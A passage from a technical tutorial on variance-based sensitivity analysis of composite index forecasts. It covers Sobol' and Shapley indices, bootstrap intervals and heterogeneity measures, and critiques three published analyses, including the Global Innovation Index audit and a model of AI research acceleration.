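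Puy and colleagues use this pair of formulas by default. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) offers newer ones and reports a test in which the current first-order estimator performed poorly. The newer formulas also need the reverse exchange, with columns from $P$ put into $Q$, which raises the number of runs to $2N(k+1)$. In *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) compared sampling designs for the total-order index and found that two matrices performed better than more. For most composite indices, the default pair with a large $N$ is good enough.

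### Bootstrap intervals and negative estimates

The bootstrap gives an interval for each sensitivity index without new runs. The analyst draws $N$ row numbers at random, with replacement, and recalculates the sensitivity indices from those rows, keeping together all the composite index values that belong to the same row number. After 1,000 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each sensitivity index give its 95% interval.

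Puy and colleagues tried this on a standard test function with eight inputs, using 10,240 runs. The most important input had a first-order index of 0.72 (interval 0.58 to 0.85) and a total-order index of 0.80 (interval 0.73 to 0.87). These intervals overlap too much to show the interactions that the function is known to have. The third input had a first-order index of 0.025 (interval −0.005 to 0.054).

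An estimate of a variance share can be negative even though the true share can't be. The formula for $S_i$ averages products that may be positive or negative, so chance can push the average below zero when the true share is small. With only 100 rows, the weight's estimate in the example would have a standard error of about 0.03 and would be negative in roughly one analysis in ten. The analyst should report such an estimate with its interval and treat it as indistinguishable from zero. A clearly negative estimate is more likely to come from a coding error, such as exchanging the wrong column. Jansen's formula averages squares, so its estimates are never negative.

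Puy and colleagues also calculate the indices of a dummy input that has no effect on the output, so any value it gets is approximation error. In their test, the third input's total-order index of 0.035 was below the dummy's upper limit, so they couldn't distinguish that index from error.

### Why rankings settle first

An analyst may need far fewer runs to rank the inputs than to measure their shares. Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, tested this on three models of river flow. They considered the values settled when the widest 95% bootstrap interval was narrower than 0.05. The ranking was settled when important inputs moved by less than one place, on average, between almost all pairs of bootstrap samples. For total-order indices, they needed these numbers of runs:

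| Model | Uncertain parameters | Runs for a stable ranking | Runs for stable values |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyMod | 5 | 3,500 | 350,000 |
| HBV | 13 | 112,500 | 450,000 |
| SWAT | 50 | 130,000 | more than 520,000 |

If two inputs have indices of 0.6 and 0.2, errors of 0.1 don't change their order. The number of runs needed to rank inputs therefore depends on the gaps between their indices. In the example, the indices of B and the curve differ by about 0.01, and it would take roughly 400,000 runs to establish which is larger. A difference of one percentage point shouldn't affect any decision, so the analyst should report a tie instead of doing the extra runs.

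Sarrazin and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of parameters and the number of runs needed, so a sample size copied from another study is unreliable. The bootstrap intervals they use as a criterion can be too narrow, because a small sample may not contain the rare combinations of parameter values that matter most, and resampling can't add them. For some unimportant parameters, the intervals first grew as the sample increased and only later shrank.

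They also tested whether it was safe to fix the parameters that looked unimportant. They fixed these parameters at 20 different sets of values, ran the model 1,600 times for each set, and compared the output distributions with those from runs in which everything varied. For SWAT, the common rule of fixing every parameter with a total-order index below 0.01 would have fixed parameters that still affected the output. A composite index usually runs fast enough for the same check, and an analyst should do it before permanently removing an input.

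### Correlated inputs and grouping

The pick-freeze method fails if the analyst exchanges the columns of correlated inputs separately. Taking $K$ from one row and $r$ and $t_0$ from another combines parameters that don't belong to the same fit. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains that, in general, mixing two independent draws produces a valid draw from the joint distribution only if the inputs are independent.

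The simplest solution is to exchange all three columns together. The curve then counts as one input, independent of $G$, $B$ and $w$, and all the formulas above apply. The results differ a lot from those of a program that ignores the correlations:

| Input | Share with correlated curve parameters | Share if the program ignores the correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of B | 36% | 20% |
| Curve of A | 35% | 64% |
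| Goalpost | 25% | 14% |
| Weight | 4% | 2% |

As in the tornado chart, ignoring the correlations makes the curve look like the clear priority for research. It appears three times as important as B, but the two are about equally important.

Grouping doesn't show which of the three parameters matters most. Knowing which one does is useful if the analyst has a source of information about just one of them, such as the ceilings in other countries. But when inputs are correlated, their first-order indices don't divide up the variance. The first-order indices of $K$, $r$ and $t_0$ add up to 39% of the index variance, although the curve as a whole accounts for only 35%. They overlap because learning the growth rate also gives some information about the ceiling.

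### Shapley effects

Shapley effects divide the variance among correlated inputs without any overlap. According to *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects* (2020), Owen proposed them in 2014, using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine that the analyst learns the inputs one after another. Each new input explains some additional variance, but the amount depends on which inputs are already known. The Shapley effect of an input is the average of this amount over all possible orders:

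$$\text{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{u \subseteq \sim i} \binom{k-1}{|u|}^{-1} \frac{V[E(y \mid x_u, x_i)] - V[E(y \mid x_u)]}{V(y)}$$

The sum covers every set $u$ of other inputs, including the empty set, and $|u|$ is the number of inputs in it. The effects are never negative and always add up to 1. If the inputs are independent, each input's effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of the interactions it takes part in, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains for three inputs.

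For a linear model with normal inputs, there is an exact solution, and *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects* uses it as an approximation for nonlinear models. In the example this gives:

| Parameter | First-order index | Total-order index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$, ceiling | 26.5% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| $t_0$, midpoint | 7.2% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| $r$, growth rate | 5.1% | 2.7% | 3.3% |

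The Shapley effects add up to the curve's 35% share of the output variance, and the ceiling accounts for three quarters of that share. The first-order indices of $r$ and $t_0$ are higher than their total-order indices, which can't happen when the inputs are independent.

One drawback of Shapley effects is that they combine the influence of interactions and correlations in a single number. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists this as a limitation. Because of correlation, an input that doesn't appear in the formula for the output can still get a large effect. For example, if the output equals one normal input, and a second input has a correlation of 0.8 with it, the second input gets a Shapley effect of 32%. This is reasonable as an indication of what the analyst could learn by measuring the second input, but it doesn't mean that changing that input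 would change the output.

The other drawback is that Shapley effects are hard to calculate. The program has to estimate the variance explained by many sets of inputs, and to draw some inputs from their distribution given the values of others. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* needs only $N(k+1)$ runs, but it assumes that these conditional draws are available. They are easy to make for a multivariate normal distribution but hard for most others. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (2026) produces them with pairs of Markov chains, which is a complicated method to use for a composite index.

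Broto, Bachoc and colleagues (2018) show in *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* that Shapley effects can be estimated more efficiently when correlated inputs fall into groups that are independent of each other. If the output is a sum of one function per group, the analyst can divide each group's variance separately, as in the table above. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) examines another option, which is to report two versions of each index, one that includes the effect of an input's dependence on the others and one that excludes it. For most forecasts, it is best to report results by group and use Shapley effects only when somebody has to choose between inputs within a group.

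### The shares depend on the output

A variance share belongs to one particular output. In the example, these are the approximate first-order indices for four outputs:

| Output | Curve of A | Forecast of B | Goalpost | Weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index in year 15 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Index in year 20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Change from year 15 to year 20 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
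| Whether the year-15 index exceeds its median | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.65 |

By year 20 the ceiling matters much more, so the curve accounts for more than half of the variance. B doesn't affect the change between the two years, because the example gives it the same score in both. An analyst who wants to know whether the index will improve can therefore ignore B, although B has the largest share in year 15.

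The last row concerns a yes-or-no outcome. If the index is nearly linear and normal, two iterations that share only input $i$ have index values with a correlation of $S_i$. The covariance of the two yes-or-no outcomes is then $\arcsin(S_i)/2\pi$. The variance of an outcome with a probability of 50% is 1/4, so the first-order index for the event is

$$S_i^{\text{event}} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(S_i)$$

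These first-order indices add up to 0.65, and interactions account for the other 0.35. The threshold creates these interactions, because whether a high value of B lifts the composite index above the median depends on the values of the other inputs. The composite index itself has almost no interactions. Interactions account for a larger share of the variance when the event is rarer. The composite index has about a 10% chance of exceeding 75, and the first-order indices for that event add up to about 0.44.

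The total-order indices for exceeding the median are 0.56 for B, 0.55 for the curve, 0.46 for the goalpost and 0.18 for the weight. For an event, the total-order index shows how often an input decides the outcome of a single iteration. Despite the weight's index of 0.18, fixing it at 0.5 would change only which iterations exceed the median and leave the probability of exceeding it at about 50%. An analyst who only wants to report the probability should fix the input and check whether the probability changes.

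### Estimates from existing iterations

An analyst who has stored the inputs and index values of an ordinary simulation can estimate first-order indices without more runs. If the model is nearly linear and the inputs are independent, an input's first-order index is approximately the square of its correlation with the index. B's correlation with the index is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 0.36. For the curve, the analyst can use the number of devices.

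A linear regression of the index on all the inputs gives nearly the same shares, along with $R^2$, the fraction of the variance that a linear formula explains. In the example $R^2$ is about 0.98, so curvature and interactions contribute little. With 10,000 ordinary iterations, the standard error of B's share is about 0.008, compared with roughly 0.02 for a pick-freeze analysis with the same number of runs. If $R^2$ were 0.6, regression would leave 40% of the variance unexplained, and the analyst would need another method.

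Rank correlation uses each value's position in the sorted list instead of the value itself. It works well if the index always rises or always falls with an input, even along a curve, and extreme values hardly affect it. It is useful for ranking inputs, but its square isn't a share of the variance of the original index. Both rank correlation and ordinary correlation can be zero for an important input if the index is highest in the middle of that input's range.

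Binning can detect such an input. The analyst sorts the iterations by the input, divides them into bins with equal numbers of iterations, calculates the mean index in each bin, and divides the variance of these means by the total variance. This applies the definition of $S_i$ to narrow ranges of the input instead of exact values. Puy and colleagues plot the means of 30 bins to show which inputs matter.

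With too few iterations, binning makes an input with no effect appear to have one, because the bin means differ by chance. With $m$ bins and $N$ iterations, this adds about $(m-1)/N$ to that input's index. For 30 bins and 1,000 iterations, that is 0.029, almost as much as the weight's true share. For 10,000 iterations, it is 0.003. The documentation *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Model Outputs and Importance Measures* also lists an R function that estimates first-order indices by ranking, which avoids choosing the number of bins.

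These methods don't give total-order indices. If the inputs are independent and their first-order indices add up to nearly 1, there are hardly any interactions, so each input's total-order index is almost equal to its first-order index and a pick-freeze analysis would add little. This is the case for the example's composite index in year 15, but not for the yes-or-no outcome.

### When variance is a poor measure

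Variance gives great weight to extreme values. Puy and colleagues warn that it may not represent uncertainty well if the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. Suppose an output is the product of two independent log-normal quantities, and the logarithm of each has a variance of 2. Each quantity accounts for half of the variance of the output's logarithm. For the output itself, each has a first-order index of only 0.12, and their interaction accounts for 76% of the variance. Most of the output's variance comes from rare iterations in which both quantities are very high.

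If readers think in ratios, the analyst should divide the variance of the output's logarithm. A date that may never arrive, such as the year in which A reaches 85 devices, has no variance to divide, because some iterations have no date. The analyst can instead examine whether A has reached that level by a certain year.

The delta index avoids variance altogether. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes it as a powerful and flexible alternative. It compares the output's distribution before and after fixing an input:

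$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,E\left[\int \left| g(y) - g(y \mid x_i) \right| dy\right]$$

Here $g$ is the probability density of the output. The delta index is 0 if the input doesn't affect the output's distribution, and it stays the same if we take the logarithm of the output. But delta indices don't add up to a total, so they can't show what share of the uncertainty would disappear if an input were known. They also take many iterations to compute, because the program has to estimate densities. Variance is the better choice for a composite index that is capped or nearly normal.

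### Importance that changes from region to region

One set of shares can also hide differences between parts of the output's range. Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Importance*, propose a heterogeneity index to measure these differences. The analyst divides the iterations into regions by the value of the output or of one input. The default is five regions with equal numbers of iterations. In each region, the program calculates the inputs' shares, splitting each pair's interaction equally between the two inputs, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. The distance between two regions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, and the index is the average distance over all pairs of regions. With only two regions, if two inputs have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in one and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other, the index is 0.6.

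In a model of river flooding with eight uncertain inputs, dividing the water depth into five equal regions gave an index of 0.19. Floods happened in 0.03% of runs, so even the top region contained hardly any floods. When Kozlova and colleagues compared flood runs with all others, the index was about 0.64. In ordinary conditions the flow rate accounted for most of the variance in water depth, while during floods a coefficient for the riverbed's resistance to flow mattered more.

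This took three million runs, which produced only 900 to 1,000 floods. Across ten repetitions, the shares during floods added up to between 0.31 and 0.97 before rescaling, so their absolute sizes were unreliable. For regions of equal size, about 10,000 runs were usually enough. The method also ignores interactions among three or more inputs and can miss a reversal in the direction of an effect. In a model of the carbon footprint of wooden pallets, using a pallet more often reduced emissions if it ended up in a landfill but raised them if it was incinerated. The heterogeneity index for the type of disposal was only 0.03, because variance measures the size of an effect and not its sign.

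In a region defined by the output, the inputs are correlated even if the analyst drew them independently. Among iterations with a high index, for example, a low B usually comes with a high A, because otherwise the index wouldn't be high. The inputs' shares then no longer separate their contributions to the variance. Regions defined by an independent input don't have this problem.

In the two-component example, the weight is the input to examine this way:

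| | Share of B | Share of the curve | Share of the goalpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on A of 0.4 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| Weight on A of 0.6 | 21% | 46% | 33% |

The distance between these two sets of shares is 0.36. The weight accounts for only 4% of the variance, but it determines whether the organisation should pay for better data on B or on A. The organisation should therefore try to settle the weight before paying for either.

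## Three published analyses and what they found

A composite index forecast is uncertain because of both its method and its data. In 2005, Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola varied only the method of the Technology Achievement Index, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) does the same in its yearly audit of the Global Innovation Index. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* fixes the formula and varies only its inputs. Their outputs also differ: the gap between two countries' scores, a ranking of 139 economies, and a yes-or-no forecast.

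### The gap between Singapore and the Netherlands

The technology achievement index covers 72 countries and has eight components. Saisana and colleagues varied ten uncertain inputs: the normalisation method, the weighting scheme (how interviewees were asked for weights), and the choice of interviewee for each of the eight weights. They calculated the index 11,264 times. A pick-freeze analysis of ten inputs with 512 rows needs that many calculations (2 × 512 × 11) if it exchanges columns in both directions.

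One output was the difference between the scores of Singapore and the Netherlands. Singapore led in about 65% of runs, although UNDP's original 2001 ranking placed the Netherlands 6th and Singapore 10th. Even if we count only the 1,024 independent rows, the 65% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so more runs would not have settled which country is ahead.

For this gap, the normalisation method had a first-order index of 0.00 and a total-order index of 0.03. An analyst who cares only about these two countries could pick either method, though 0.03 still corresponds to about a sixth of the gap's standard deviation. The weighting scheme had a first-order index of 0.14 and a total-order index of 0.56. The first-order indices of all ten inputs added up to 0.52, so interactions caused almost half of the variance.

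That is a lot for an output that is close to a weighted sum, and the design may explain most of it. Suppose each interviewee gave two answers for a weight, one under each scheme, and the program draws an interviewee and a scheme. If a person's two answers are unrelated and both schemes give the same average, knowing only the interviewee removes half of the variance in the weight, and knowing only the scheme removes none. The other half is an interaction, because determining the weight requires knowing both.

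If the schemes' averages differ enough to account for 14% of the variance, the remaining 86% splits equally. The scheme's total-order index is then 0.14 + 0.43 = 0.57, and the first-order indices also add up to 0.57. The published figures are 0.56 and 0.52. With 512 rows, errors of several hundredths are likely, so the results are about what one would expect if people's answers under one scheme had little to do with their answers under the other. Other factors, such as interactions from rescaling the weights, could also explain the results, so it would be worth comparing each interviewee's two sets of answers before treating the scheme as a deep methodological choice.

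A clearer problem is that the program chose a separate interviewee for each weight. With 20 interviewees, as in the version by Nardo and colleagues, the chance that all eight weights come from the same person is about 1 in 1.3 billion, so practically none of the 11,264 runs used a set of weights that anyone had proposed.

Drawing each weight separately can make the spread too narrow. Suppose an index has two components, and half of the interviewees choose weights of 0.7 and 0.3 while the other half choose 0.3 and 0.7. Half of the time, separate draws produce either 0.7 and 0.7 or 0.3 and 0.3. Rescaling turns both pairs into 0.5 and 0.5, which nobody chose, so the variance of each weight is half of what it should be.

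Drawing each weight separately can also make the spread too wide. If Singapore has the same lead on two components, and everyone who gives one of them more weight gives the other correspondingly less, the disagreement has no effect on the gap, but separate draws would still make it vary. Nardo and colleagues avoided both errors by drawing one interviewee per iteration and using that person's complete set of weights. This also reduces the eight inputs to one, so the sensitivity analysis takes less computation.

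### Intervals for 139 ranks

The Global Innovation Index (GII) of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) combines 78 indicators into seven groups called pillars. Five pillars describe inputs to innovation, such as institutions and infrastructure, and two describe outputs. Each set forms a sub-index, and the GII is the plain average of the two sub-indices. Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, recalculated it 5,000 times with random combinations of these choices:

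| Choice | Published index | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each input pillar in its sub-index | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Weight of each output pillar in its sub-index | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Missing data | no estimates | no estimates, or estimates from either of two methods |
| Average of the pillars | arithmetic | arithmetic or geometric |

One method of estimating missing data fits a statistical model to the indicators, and the other averages the values of the most similar economies. Leaving a gap open also affects an economy's average. If an economy scores 40 and 50 on two indicators and the third is missing, its average is 45, the same as if the third score were 45. If the true score is 15, reporting it would lower the average to 35. Lagüera González and colleagues warn that this could encourage economies not to report low values.

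The two averages in the table belong to a family called the generalised mean:

$$I = \left(\sum_i w_i s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With an exponent $p$ of 1 this is the arithmetic average, and as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric average. The audit also includes exponents of 0.5 and 0.25. With equal weights and scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic average is 50, the exponents of 0.5 and 0.25 give 40 and 35, and the geometric average is 30, so an analyst can choose an average between the arithmetic and the geometric.

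For 85 of the 139 economies, the 90% interval for the rank was less than 10 places wide. For seven, it was more than 20 places wide:

| Economy | Published rank | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 62 | 21 |
| Seychelles | 75 | 29 |
| Botswana | 87 | 24 |
| Brunei Darussalam | 88 | 33 |
| Ghana | 101 | 21 |
| Madagascar | 120 | 26 |
| Malawi | 125 | 23 |

That leaves 47 economies in between. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals wider than 20 places. Lagüera González and colleagues attribute the improvement since then to a rule requiring each economy to have data for at least 66% of the indicators in each sub-index. This suggests that a stricter entry rule can improve a ranking more than a better way of filling gaps in the data.

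These figures come from the audit's results section, and its conclusion differs in places. In the conclusion, 90 economies have intervals of 10 places or fewer, and 81% are within three places of their median rank, compared with 73% in the results section. The conclusion also lists Qatar, Iran and Barbados as highly sensitive, along with Madagascar and Brunei. The results section counts intervals of "less than 10" places rather than "10 or fewer", which could explain the different number of economies but not the other discrepancies. The results section is the better source because it states the width of each wide interval.

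Every published rank lies within its 90% interval, which the audit treats as reassuring. This is weak evidence, because the simulated weights are centred on the published ones and the simulation includes the published methods, so a published rank would have to be very unusual among its own variants to fall outside. The interval widths are more informative, but they are measured in places rather than points. Where scores are close together, a tiny change in score can move an economy several places. The more common 95% interval would be about a fifth wider if the simulated ranks were roughly normally distributed, so fewer than 85 economies would probably have intervals narrower than 10 places.

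Lagüera González and colleagues ask readers to consider these intervals when interpreting year-to-year changes in an economy's rank. An interval for the change in rank, calculated with the same draws for both years, would be more useful. New entrants can also affect ranks. The number of economies grew from 133 to 139 in 2025, so an economy could drop up to six places without any economy already in the index overtaking it.

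### Which choices moved the ranks

The audit's sensitivity analysis keeps the weights at their published values and changes the treatment of missing data, the averaging method, or both. Only Botswana's GII rank moves by more than 20 places, and this happens when both change. Lagüera González and colleagues conclude that neither choice heavily influences the GII.

This design can't show how much the weights contribute, or whether they interact with the choice of average, because it holds them fixed. An interaction is plausible for an economy with one very weak pillar, since a geometric average penalises that weakness more when the pillar has a high weight. The other six wide intervals don't have to be due to the weights, because an interval's width and a shift from the published rank measure different things. An interval 22 places wide may extend only 11 places on each side of the published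 rank, so it doesn't require any single change of method to shift the rank by more than 20 places.

JRC could answer the question from its 5,000 simulations without running any more. The simulations cover six combinations of missing-data treatment and type of average, with about 830 runs in each if the combinations are equally likely. By grouping the runs by combination, JRC could estimate how much of the variance in an economy's rank is due to the two choices together. The rest is due to the weights and their interactions with the two choices.

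The audit also tests "benefit of the doubt" weighting, which gives each economy the weights most favourable to it. No pillar may contribute less than 5% or more than 20% of an economy's total score. Switzerland is the only economy with a perfect score of 1.00, and Sweden follows with 0.997. The results have a correlation of 0.995 with the GII, partly because of these limits, as the audit acknowledges. For Venezuela, the limits exclude the official weights, because one pillar makes up 35.5% of its official score. Its "best" score is therefore lower than its rescaled official one. An analyst who uses this method should check that the limits allow the weights already in use.

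WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026*, published on 29 September 2026, again ranks 139 economies and includes a new JRC audit. Intervals for 2026 ranks should come from that audit rather than from the 2025 widths, because an economy's missing data and the gap between its score and those of its neighbours in the ranking can change within a year.

### A forecast with two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, asks whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself, with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. In the model, this requires two conditions. AI has to become more efficient fast enough, meaning that it does more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. It also has to become capable of new research tasks fast enough. Each condition is a ratio that must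 exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\, s\, g_h}{(1-\sigma)\, g_R}$$

The efficiency ratio $r_E$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The capability ratio $r_C$ does the same for the maximum amount of research that would be possible if only the tasks left to humans limited it. The six inputs are:

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution | First-order index |
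|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_\nu$, growth of efficiency per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal | 0.45 |
| $g_R$, growth of research labour per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform | 0.11 |
| $g_h$, growth of METR's time horizon per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal | 0.00 |
| $s$, share of that growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform | 0.01 |
| $k$, how quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform | 0.02 |
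| $\sigma$, how well research tasks can replace each other | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform | 0.02 |

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by 2.5 each year. The input $k$ sets how much work is automated as time horizons lengthen. At its baseline value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

The outcome depends on the smaller of the two ratios, which is their generalised mean with an exponent of minus infinity. Unlike in a weighted index, a high value of one ratio can't make up for a low value of the other. An index that must not let strengths offset weaknesses would behave the same way.

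Tadepalli drew all six inputs independently 200,000 times, using the same $g_R$ for both ratios within a draw:

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. If the conditions were independent, both would hold in about 48% of draws. The observed share is slightly higher because both ratios depend on $g_R$, and slow growth in research labour increases both.

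The 49% is a share of draws from "input distributions chosen to span the published evidence", with a Monte Carlo error of only 0.1 percentage points. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, and that the data are too noisy and too historical to support a precise probability. A more robust result, in Tadepalli's view, is that efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws. The comparison doesn't depend on $g_R$, which cancels when one ratio is divided by the other.

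### Why 3.45 became 2.01

With every input at its baseline, the capability ratio is 3.45, but its simulated median is 2.01. This isn't a coding error. The ranges of $k$ and $\sigma$ extend much further below their baselines than above them, so most draws of these inputs are lower than the baseline. The baselines are at about the 72nd percentile for $k$ and the 73rd for $\sigma$. We can move the inputs one after another from their baselines to the medians of their distributions:

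| Inputs | Capability ratio |
|---|---|
| All at their baselines | 3.45 |
| $k$ reduced from 1.31 to 0.99 | 2.60 |
| $\sigma$ also reduced from 0.61 to 0.415 | 1.73 |
| $s$ also raised from 0.46 to 0.51 | 1.92 |
| Simulated median | 2.01 |

The last step, from 1.92 to 2.01, comes mostly from the $1-\sigma$ term in the denominator, because raising $\sigma$ increases the ratio more than lowering $\sigma$ by the same amount reduces it.

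The lower ends of both ranges come from other readings of the evidence. The baseline for $k$ comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours gives a $k$ of 0.52, and real issues from open-source projects give 1.87. No direct estimate of $\sigma$ exists, so Tadepalli took the baseline and upper limit from another model of AI automation. The lower limit of 0 means that no research task can replace another.

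Extending the ranges to these values is reasonable, but the uniform and log-uniform distributions then give the baselines no special weight. If the baselines are the best estimates, distributions with medians at the baselines would be more suitable; if they aren't, 2.01 is the better central figure. The choice has a limited effect on the main result, because neither $k$ nor $\sigma$ enters the efficiency ratio. Even if the capability condition always held, both conditions would hold in only 56% of draws.

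### What learning the efficiency rate would settle

Learning the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove an expected 45% of the variance in the yes-or-no outcome. With a probability of 49%, the outcome has a variance of 0.25, so about 0.14 would remain. An outcome with a probability of 84% or 16% has about the same variance. Tadepalli also sorted the draws by growth rate. Both conditions held in none of the slowest fifth of draws and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

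The six first-order indices add up to 0.61. Learning the five other inputs together would remove 24% of the variance, so 76% would remain if only the growth rate of efficiency were unknown. Its total-order index is therefore 0.76. These figures are enough to divide up the whole variance:

| Source of variance in the outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency alone | 45% |
| The five other inputs, each alone | 16% |
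| Interactions among those five | 8% |
| Interactions between them and the growth of efficiency | 31% |

All of these interactions come from turning the two ratios into a yes-or-no outcome. The logarithm of each ratio has no interactions because it is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. In an analysis of the efficiency ratio itself, $g_\nu$ would account for about 85% of the variance of its logarithm and $g_R$ for the other 15%.

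The index of 0.00 for the growth of the time horizon also needs care, because it depends on the range given to that input. Tadepalli uses METR's trend since 2023, which is reasonable because companies have mainly applied AI to research in this period. With the slower trend for 2019 to 2025, the growth rate would be 1.29 instead of 1.93. The median capability ratio would drop to about 1.35, and by a rough calculation both conditions would hold in about 39% of draws. Efficiency would be the lower ratio in a little over 60% of draws instead of 80%. The choice of trend can therefore change the result by ten percentage points even though the input's index is zero, because the input's range doesn't cover that choice.

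The most important input, $g_\nu$, has a similar problem. It pools four published growth rates: 1.17, with a weight of one half, and 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, with a weight of one sixth each. The spread of the pooled distribution is the average of the spreads within the four sources, so it doesn't include the disagreement between them. The estimate of 0.09 is far below the resulting range of 0.42 to 2.02. Picking one source at random in each draw, as one would with experts who disagree, would keep that estimate in the analysis.

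By a rough calculation, this would put the efficiency ratio above 1 in about 57% of draws, almost the same as the published 56%. The share barely changes because, although the very low estimate now fails the condition in practically every draw, it no longer pulls down the estimate with the most weight. However, the interval for the efficiency ratio would extend much lower.

Tadepalli justifies the independent draws by saying that the inputs come from unrelated data. This is not quite true of $k$ and $g_h$, which both come from METR's set of tasks. Their indices are 0.02 and 0.00, so a correlation between them would probably matter little here, but assuming independence could be a serious mistake for two inputs with large indices.

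### What each analysis held fixed

| Analysis | Varied | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Saisana and colleagues | normalisation, weighting scheme, weights | type of average, choice of components, data |
| Lagüera González and colleagues | pillar weights, missing data, type of average | normalisation, treatment of outliers, choice of indicators, equal weight of the two sub-indices, all observed data |
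| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | six inputs | the formula, the periods behind the growth rates, independence of the inputs |

The most serious omission from the 2005 analysis was probably the type of average, which strongly affected the ranking when Nardo and colleagues varied it. The finding that normalisation hardly matters is also limited to one pair of countries and an arithmetic average.

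The GII audit holds fixed some choices that JRC itself questions. WIPO adjusted 34 of the 78 indicators because of extreme values, 23 by pulling in up to five values and 11 by taking logarithms. Lagüera González and colleagues suggest allowing up to seven adjusted values, which would make logarithms unnecessary for 8 of the 11. They also recommend moving a new indicator, the "youth demographic dividend", out of the core of the index. It has a correlation of −0.76 with the GII and tends to favour African economies. The simulations include neither proposal, so the intervals don't show how far ranks would move if WIPO followed the advice. Both would be easy to add as random switches.

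Leaving out data errors is easier to defend in the audit than in a forecast. The audit tests whether a published ranking depends on its builders' choices, so it makes sense to keep the data fixed. A forecast of one economy's GII rank for 2030 would also need future indicator values for all 139 economies, because its rank can fall if others improve, even when its own score is certain. The resulting intervals could be much wider than those in the audit.

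Tadepalli's analysis has the opposite gap, with wide ranges for the inputs but only one formula. That formula leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The growth rates also cover different periods. The main efficiency estimate uses data from April 2024 to November 2025, while the research labour figures start in late 2022. If research staff grew at a different pace in those later months, the efficiency ratio divides two growth rates that aren't comparable, and drawing each from a wider distribution would not fix that.

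## Uncertainty that the sampled parameters do not include

A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs it varies. An input held at one value adds nothing to the variance, so its sensitivity index is zero, however much the forecast depends on it. In the example, the analyst draws the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint thousands of times, but every draw produces a logistic curve. More draws would not cover structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the form of the model, such as whether the curve is logistic.

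### Curves that agree until the data stop

The example's logistic curve starts out close to the exponential curve $80\,e^{0.4(t-10)}$. The exponential is higher by a factor of $1 + e^{0.4(t-10)}$, which is 1.135 in year 5 and 8.4 in year 15. The table also includes the Gompertz curve $174\,e^{-1.47\,e^{-0.136(t-10)}}$, which is S-shaped and flattens more gradually than a logistic curve.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Gompertz |
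|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
| 15 | 70.5 | 591 | 82.6 |
| 20 | 78.6 | 4,368 | 119.3 |

An analyst with data up to year 10 can rule out the exponential, because it is twice as high as the last measurement. The Gompertz curve is harder to rule out, because up to year 10 it stays within one device of the logistic curve and the measurements scatter by about three. In year 15 the Gompertz curve would raise the index from 69.1 to 75.9, still inside the 95% interval of 59 to 79. In year 20 it would raise the index to 96, well above that year's interval of 61 to 87.

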